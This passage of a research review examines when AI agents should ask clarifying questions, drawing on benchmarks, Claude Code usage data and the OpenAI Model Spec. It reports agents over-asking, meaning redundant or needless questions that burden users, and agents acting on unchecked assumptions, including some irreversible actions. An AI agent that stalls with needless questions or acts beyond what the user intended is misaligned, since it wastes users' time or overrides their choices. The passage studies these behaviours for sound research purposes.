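A question the user cannot answer takes up their time and gives the agent more text but no new facts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that as the number of questions rose, the share the user could answer fell and success levelled off. About 1.1 of CLARITI's three questions (37%) were answerable. GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions, of which about 1.9 were answerable.

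Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that the useless exchanges also do harm by distracting the agent, an effect they call context pollution. Their evidence is a version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions. It asked 2.5 questions per task and solved 24.4% of tasks, hardly more than the agent solved with no questions. However, 34% of its questions were still answerable, only three points lower than CLARITI's share. GPT-5 nano had the same share and solved 29.6%, so something besides answerability must have changed when the reward was removed.

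A simpler explanation for the levelling-off is that difficult tasks lead to more questions and fail more often anyway. An experiment can rule this out by varying how many questions an agent may ask on the same tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* reports such a test on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. After each step, a second model, called the clarifier, could ask a simulated user a question. As the limit on questions rose from zero to a moderate level, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%. At higher limits, it levelled off or fell, most clearly on the airline tasks.

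A limit of two questions did not raise success. Most of the improvement came between limits of six and 16, and higher limits made the conversations longer without raising success further. The clarifier may have asked fewer questions than the limit allowed. The paper attributes the decline in success to redundant exchanges that disrupt the agent's reasoning. The peak success rate of 21% is best treated as approximate, because the same agent solved only 18% of the tasks in another test where it had the full request from the start.

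When users have limited patience, as in the tests with a patience budget, a wasted question also leaves less room for a useful one.

### Long tasks with details removed

*LHAW* studies tasks that take an agent dozens of steps or more. A language model splits a complete request into pieces of information, rates how critical and how guessable each piece is, and deletes one or two of them. Agents then attempt the shortened task several times to test whether the missing information matters. This produced 285 tasks from three existing benchmarks.

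The agents were five models from late 2025, four of which also attempted the coding tasks. They could question a simulated user who knew the deleted details, and they were told in their instructions that critical information might be missing. The table gives average success rates. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark | Full request | Details removed | Details removed, agent can ask |
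|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

On MCP-Atlas, asking questions restored 29 of the 52 points lost. The other two benchmarks include several shortened versions of some tasks, so their first column is less comparable with the others. Still, asking clearly restored a much smaller share of the loss on office work.

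The benefit of asking depended on whether the task could be done without the missing detail. On the MCP-Atlas tasks that could not, asking raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 14% to 70%. On the tasks where agents could reliably infer the detail, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, though there were only 20 such tasks.

Without asking questions, Gemini 3 Flash solved 19% of the office requests when a detail was replaced by a vague phrase such as "the file", compared with 30% when the detail was deleted. A vague phrase may hide the gap from the agent, which then makes a confident guess.

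### Over-asking and under-asking

A language model also reviewed the runs in which an agent asked at least one question. It marked over-asking when the agent repeated itself, asked about something the request already stated, or asked many questions for little benefit. It marked under-asking when the agent asked too little about critical gaps or started work on an assumption it should have checked. The table shows these marks alongside the agents' behaviour on the coding tasks, which Claude Opus 4.5 did not attempt.

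| Model | Over-asking | Under-asking | Coding runs with a question | Gain from asking, coding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% | 81% | +22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% | 11% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% | 12% | +4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% | 0% | −1 |

GPT-5.2 stands out for over-asking. The models differ less in under-asking, but those figures leave out the worst cases, where the agent asks nothing at all. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on the coding tasks, so its 31% under-asking figure excludes them.

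Whether GPT-5.2 asks too many questions depends on the task. On MCP-Atlas, it asked about 1.7 times per run and gained 32 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked about 0.8 times and gained 31, so about half of GPT-5.2's questions added little or nothing. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, while the models that rarely asked gained almost nothing. If a wrong fix would cause serious problems, a user would probably accept some needless questions for that improvement.

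These counts also understate how much GPT-5.2 asks of the user, because it often packs several questions into one. The reviewing model found faults in GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of runs, mostly for this reason.

*LHAW* also includes a test that comes close to measuring how the benefit changes with the number of questions asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the same MCP-Atlas tasks with different notes about how busy the user was. The score is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent reached.

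| Note to the agent | Questions per run | Checkpoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot ask | 0 | 39.3% |
| User is very busy and should not be disturbed | 0.41 | 56.0% |
| No note | 0.62 | 62.6% |
| User is busy but available | 0.80 | 63.1% |
| User is waiting to answer | 0.89 | 64.9% |

The first 0.41 questions per run added 16.7 points, or about 40 points per question. Each extra question added about 32 points between the busy user and no note, but only about 9 between no note and the waiting user. The agent evidently asked its most useful questions even when it was reluctant to interrupt. Adding a note about the user's time also takes much less work than retraining a model, although in this test asking the busy user fewer questions still led to a worse result.

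### Measuring regret

*One More Turn, Less Regret* introduces RegretBench, which compares an agent with a reference plan for the same request. The agent's success rate and question count alone do not show whether it made good choices, because some requests need more clarification than others.

RegretBench represents each request as a graph that contains the possible intents, the variables that distinguish them, the questions that would reveal each variable, and the replies a user might give. The agent never sees the graph. It asks in its own words, and the benchmark matches each question to a variable, or marks it as unsupported if it fits none. The scores are:

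reward = 1 if the agent picks the right intent (otherwise 0) − cost of the agent's text − penalties

regret = reward of the reference plan − reward of the agent

normalised regret = regret / (reward of the reference plan − reward of answering at once)

The agent is penalised for behaviour such as asking unsupported questions, repeating questions, and failing to commit before the turns run out. A normalised regret of 0 means the agent did as well as the reference plan, and 1 means it did no better than an immediate guess.

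In one benchmark request, the user asks who the main actors are in the film *Red Dust*, a title that several films share. Suppose four films are equally likely, each question lowers the reward by 0.05, a useless question lowers it by a further 0.10, and the final answer carries no penalty. In the reference plan, the agent asks for the year and then answers, so its reward is 0.95.

| What the agent does | Reward | Regret | Normalised regret |
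|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the year, then answers | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for the year, asks again to confirm, then answers | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Guesses at once | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Asks something useless, then guesses | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.21 |

The second and third agents each depart from the plan by one question. The penalty is 0.15 for asking one too many and 0.70 for asking one too few, because an unnecessary question wastes a little time, while skipping a necessary one usually leads to the wrong film.

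The main test used 6,287 questions with several possible readings. GPT-5 Nano played a cooperative user, and agents could ask clarifying questions for up to five turns. The table gives five of the 16 results.

| Model | Right intent | Average turns | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
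| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 found the right intent equally often, but Scout took almost one more turn. Scout's normalised regret was 0.97, so by this measure its questions were hardly worth asking.

K2-Think V2's very high regret comes more from the length of its output than from its questions. The cost term counts the tokens the agent writes, not the user's time, and K2-Think V2's cost was about 1.1 per turn, compared with 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reference plan's average reward, which equals the sum of any agent's reward and regret, is more than 0.99, so the plan loses almost no reward by asking questions. Even an agent that asked exactly the right questions would therefore show some regret, because the tokens it writes count as a cost.

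Less helpful users made questions less productive. When the simulated user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed 1.98 turns instead of 1.07, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick kept its success rate at 77% by taking 2.03 turns instead of 1.63. Both models needed more than two turns with a user who sometimes contradicted themselves.

On a second set of requests, for products in a shop, the three models tested had normalised regrets of 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01. None did noticeably better than guessing immediately, even though they spent between two and three turns asking questions on average. The belief graph had similar trouble with shopping in Drift-Bench++.

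### Rewards that teach an agent when to ask

A benchmark can penalise bad questions after the fact, but training can discourage an agent from asking them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe CIGAsk, which trains a small language model with two rewards besides the usual one for a correct answer. One scores what the agent asks:

question reward = 0.3 × ln(P(right answer, with the user's reply) / P(right answer, without it))

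A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of the right answer before and after each reply. If a reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward for the question is 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33. If it raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the reward is only about 0.02.

The other reward depends on whether the agent asks. The agent gains 0.3 if it asks about a request that the dataset labels as ambiguous, and loses 0.3 if it answers such a request without asking. It also loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear request. It gets nothing extra for answering a clear request directly.

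Li and colleagues tested CIGAsk on 1,952 questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o simulating the user. A typical ambiguous question is underspecified because it asks for a company's operating loss carryforward without giving the year. The F1 score measures how much the words in the answer overlap with those in the correct answer. About 16% of the questions were ambiguous, and the overall asking rates in the last column are calculated from that share.

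| Version (Qwen2.5-7B) | F1 | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Asks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87% | 26% | 36% |
| Only the question reward | 0.736 | 17% | 4% | 6% |
| Only the reward for when to ask | 0.744 | 76% | 17% | 26% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 9% | 4% | 4% |

CIGAsk asks no fewer questions than the versions that lack one of the rewards. Adding the reward for when to ask raised the overall asking rate from 6% to 36% and the F1 score by 0.059. Because clear requests are so common, about six in ten of the requests on which CIGAsk asked a question did not need one.

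It still asks far less than a model that always asks first. The untrained Qwen model's F1 score fell from 0.312 when it answered directly to 0.177 when its prompt made it ask a clarifying question every time. When the prompt let it choose whether to ask, it asked more often about clear requests (41%) than about ambiguous ones (33%).

An agent also learns little from the penalty about when to stop asking questions. The penalty is the same for one needless question as for three. A second question about an ambiguous request carries no penalty, though the agent earns little for it if the reply adds nothing.

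### Two other ways to limit questions

The clarifier for customer service, a very small model called Qwen3-1.7B, learned from a similar reward. It scored zero if it asked nothing, and it got a negative score if an exchange made the user's true goal seem less likely.

Before training, the clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent it was helping solved 14.9% of the tasks. After training, it asked 1.3 questions and the agent solved 17.8%. With no clarifier, the agent solved 15.4%, so the untrained clarifier's questions did not help. The trained clarifier's gain over no clarifier amounts to only about two tasks on each of the two test sets, but the agent solved only 18% even when it was given the full request.

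Across five agents, the trained clarifier asked an average of 1.2 questions, compared with 2.6 for a larger model without this training. The paper reports that the trained clarifier raised average success to 27.3%, 3.7 percentage points higher than with no clarifier. However, the individual results in the paper's table average 27.0%, a gain of 3.4 points.

The two projects got different results when a model scored its own questions during training. When Li and colleagues had the model in training judge the value of its questions, instead of a frozen copy, the F1 score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. The customer service clarifier also scored its own questions, but its reward rose steadily throughout training. Freezing the judge may matter more in some setups than in others.

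Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, uses a prompt instead of training. At each step, the agent writes down two numbers, its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about what the user wants. It must ask the user a question if the uncertainty is 0.5 or more. A single confidence score would not be enough to decide when to ask, because it could be low either because the request is incomplete or because the task is hard.

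Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, removing details from half of the tasks. Agents prompted for the two numbers recognised incomplete requests much better than agents prompted for one confidence score. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed gaps and false alarms, the average rose from 0.18 to 0.46 for shopping and from 0.39 to 0.68 for household tasks.

That skill did not lead to more completed tasks. Average success was about 10% on the shopping tasks with either prompt, and on the household tasks it fell from 41% to 37%. The fall came from DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, which dropped from 54% to 23%, while the other four models improved slightly on average.

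The threshold of 0.5 seems to have been too low for DeepSeek, which asked questions on roughly 79% of the household tasks although only about half were incomplete. At 0.75, it asked on about 61%, and its success rate recovered to 35%. The same change hurt GPT-5.1, which then detected only 4% of the incomplete requests, and its success rate fell from 46% to 31%. Models use the scale so differently that a developer would have to set the threshold separately for each one.

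Over all five benchmarks, three of which had no details removed, success fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes this to "capability dilution", meaning that the agent uses part of its reasoning to debate whether the request is complete and has less left for the task. The logs support this explanation, but the average loss of 1.6 points is small, and only slightly larger than its standard error (about 1.3 points with 2,500 runs per prompt, if the runs are independent).

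### Success and question counts

The table lists the main results. For the last two sets of tasks, the papers report how often or how accurately the agent asked, but not the average number of questions.

| Tasks | Agent | Success | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, details removed | GPT-5 asks | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Coding, details removed | CLARITI asks | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Using software tools (MCP-Atlas) | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 1.7 per attempt |
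| Using software tools (MCP-Atlas) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 0.8 per attempt |
| Ambiguous questions (RegretBench) | Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 turns |
| Ambiguous questions (RegretBench) | GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 turns |
| Customer service | Untrained clarifier | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Customer service | Clarifier trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| Financial tables | CIGAsk | F1 of 0.795 | not reported; asks on 36% of requests |
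| Five agent benchmarks | One confidence score | 28.6% | not reported |
| Five agent benchmarks | Two separate scores | 27.0% | not reported |

Only rows for the same tasks can be compared with each other. Success means passing software tests in one study, choosing the right reading of a question in another, and completing at least one of three attempts on MCP-Atlas. An agent that solves 78% of the MCP-Atlas tasks with 0.8 questions per attempt may have asked the user more than two questions by the third attempt. What counts as one question also differs, since CLARITI's three questions arrive in a single message, while one question from GPT-5.2 may contain several.

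The two scores also have different upper limits, which depend on the agent doing the work. The customer service agent could reach only 18% even with the full request, so its clarifier's 17.8% is close to the best possible result. CLARITI's 36.8% is about five points below what the coding agent could reach with the full request.

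## Evidence from deployed systems

In most experiments on clarifying questions, researchers create the gaps by deleting details from complete requests. Records from deployed products show the gaps that users leave on their own. Zhang and colleagues analysed such records alongside their Drift-Bench++ benchmark and found a mismatch between the request and the user's intent in nearly a quarter of the sessions they could classify.

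### Mismatches in real sessions

The sessions come from a commercial platform that Zhang and colleagues do not name. Its agents work on long tasks with browsers, files, shell commands and scheduling tools, much like OpenClaw, an open-source system. The platform regularly samples sessions to monitor quality. For each one, it records what the user wanted, including unstated requirements that follow from the context. It also scores the result from 1 to 5 on seven measures, such as task completion, factual accuracy and efficiency.

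Zhang and colleagues studied 16,596 sessions from a ten-week period, each with at least two user messages. They used two language models from different families to judge whether a later message repaired, revised or changed the original request. For example, a user who asked for a sales summary might write back that they had meant only the European shops. Among the sessions that both models judged the same way, 23.7% contained a mismatch.

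Missing details account for only part of that figure. The mismatches covered all four of the benchmark's families of fault, which concern the user's intention, a premise of the request, a specific value (or "parameter") and how the user expressed the request. They also included all four kinds of change of mind, in which the user adds, drops or replaces a requirement, or wants something else altogether.

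The percentage could be too high or too low as an estimate of how often requests have gaps. Zhang and colleagues left out sessions with a single user message, which raises the percentage because many of those sessions probably ended when the user was satisfied. But the judges could find a mismatch only if the user brought it up, so the percentage excludes mistakes that the user missed or that made the user give up without replying.

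The judges also ignored approvals, "requested follow-up information" and the ordinary next steps of a task. This seems to include answers to the agent's questions. If so, a session in which the agent noticed a gap and asked about it would count as having no mismatch. The 23.7% would then measure only the mismatches that remained after the agents asked their questions, and more of the requests would have been incomplete at the start.

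Sessions with a mismatch needed substantially more tool calls than matched sessions without one, and received lower ratings. Some of the extra tool calls follow from the definition of a mismatch, since a user who corrects a request gives the agent more work. The lower ratings are more informative, but difficult tasks could both cause more misunderstandings and turn out worse for other reasons. The matching solves this problem only as far as it captured difficulty, which outsiders cannot check because company policy prevents Zhang and colleagues from releasing the data or explaining how the platform produced its ratings.

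The analysis also does not show whether asking questions would have helped. One question about the region would have fixed the sales summary. But a question at the start could not have revealed a wish the user formed only after seeing a first draft, and a user with a false belief might have repeated it in the answer. To measure the benefit, the platform would have to let its agents ask questions in a random half of sessions and compare the results with the other half.

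### Why a coding agent stops

Some products, such as OpenAI's research agent, ask their questions before starting. In tests by Luo and colleagues, that agent's questions covered only 7% of users' hidden intents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can stop to ask at any point in a task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. In those sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it.

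The next table gives the most common reasons for each kind of stop, as classified by Claude.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of its stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
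| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request. A choice between approaches can also reveal what the user wants, so as many as 48% of the stops may concern the user's wishes. Another 33% were for test results, passwords and other things the agent needed to work. A belief graph of what the user wants would not help much with those. The demand for diagnostic information does fit Vijayvargiya and colleagues' finding that error details matter most to a coding agent.

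In almost a third of the interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, and an earlier question might have made some of these interruptions unnecessary. Users changed the requirements in only 5%. That figure excludes changes of mind between turns, but such changes may still be less common in coding than in Drift-Bench++, where the chance of one is 60%.

Anthropic takes the increase with complexity as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That may be right, but complex tasks also take more steps, so an agent that stopped at random steps would show a similar pattern. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything, may affect the figures. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the conversations to check Claude's classifications.

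These counts do not show how the questions affected results. The closest figures come from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models and a better product could explain both changes, so the figures are not evidence that asking fewer questions improves the work.

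### Short turns and long ones

The harm from a wrong guess depends partly on how long the agent works before the user sees the result. Anthropic measured each turn from when Claude Code started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

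Suppose a question takes the user 30 seconds to answer, and a wrong assumption wastes the whole turn while the user waits. Asking saves time on average if the chance of a wrong assumption, multiplied by the length of the turn, is more than 30 seconds. For a 45-second turn, the agent should ask only if it has more than a 67% chance of being wrong, but for a 45-minute turn, a chance of just over 1% is enough.

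This favours guessing on short tasks and asking before long ones, provided the agent can tell in advance how long a task will be. The calculation assumes that the user notices the mistake as soon as the turn ends, and it counts only time, though some mistakes do lasting damage. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that use Anthropic's models through its programming interface, 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

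### Requests for permission

Coding agents also ask users for permission, which uses up some of the same patience as clarifying questions. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off these requests completely in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users evidently prefer to let the agent act and step in when something goes wrong.

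Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has tried to reduce how often its agents interrupt the user. In its Auto-review mode, a second program checks the agent's actions. When it blocks one, it tells the agent why, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without the user. About 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, but that is a share of actions rather than chats, so the two percentages do not show how much interruptions fell.

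A similar step might reduce clarifying questions, because an agent can sometimes find a missing detail in the user's files. However, approving an action does not explain what the result should be. A user can approve a command to delete files without realising that the agent has misunderstood which ones they wanted to keep.

### OpenAI's guidance on asking

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in the early 2025 version. Under this guideline, stating assumptions and asking questions are complementary ways to handle a gap in a request. OpenAI linked clarifying uncertain details to the wider aim of helping users make their own best decisions.

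The advice was a guideline, the weakest level of instruction in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explains that context alone can override a guideline. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, someone who says they need any rough draft within five minutes probably wants the model to guess.

That version also gives an example of a dangerous gap, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI tells the model to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", which leaves the model to decide when a question is needed. Checking how sensitive actions are to these assumptions is close to the value-of-information rule. OpenAI also asks for extra care with actions that are difficult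 to reverse, so the agent has more reason to ask before deleting files than before naming a folder.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company did so because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. By his account, a model should cover all readings of an ambiguous question if it can. It should check with users when they might not stand by their request on reflection, or when it sees an opportunity they might want. It should also seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

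Covering every reading can work for a trivia question, but not for the desktop, where the agent either deletes a file or keeps it.

In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI argues that a model can fail in two opposite ways. If it follows instructions only literally, it is least useful in cases the user did not anticipate. But if it "privately decides" what someone really wants, it replaces their judgment with its own. For example, a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has made.

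If a belief graph assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user wanting the rabbit to look scared, that is a prediction. An agent that draws a scared rabbit without telling the user treats that prediction as the user's choice. Stating the assumption is a reasonable compromise when the mistake is easy to fix, since the user can still object.

The update also encourages models to learn what users want without asking. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how past conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. If someone has asked for watercolours ten times, the agent can probably skip the question about style. According to Mowshowitz, the model should not overgeneralise from such evidence or let it override the details of a request,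 and should use it silently or naturally where possible. Using it silently saves the user some reading, but a wrong inference is easier to notice and correct when the model states it.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for clarifying questions. Few people would dispute that an agent should ask before it deletes everything on a desktop, but it is harder to decide whether to ask about a detail that might matter when the user might not mind being asked.

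The guidance is also a poor record of what the products do. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The October 2025 version of the Spec contained the same warning. Su and Cardie found that models often recognise an ambiguous question and answer it anyway, which is one example of how far behaviour can fall short of such advice.

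### Anthropic's reason for asking

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. Its main reason is oversight. An agent that recognises its uncertainty and stops gives people a chance to intervene, which adds to the protection from permission systems and other external safeguards.

This gives questions a benefit that value-of-information calculations leave out. Even if the answer would not change the agent's action, the user can learn from the question what the agent is about to do and may then spot a problem the agent had not considered.

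People may not use that opportunity well. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who answered questions accepted more of the faulty recommendations than people who answered none. The participants were choosing everyday products and services, and programmers reviewing an agent's work may be more careful. Still, a developer who wants questions to improve oversight would need to check how many of the agent's mistakes users catch after answering.
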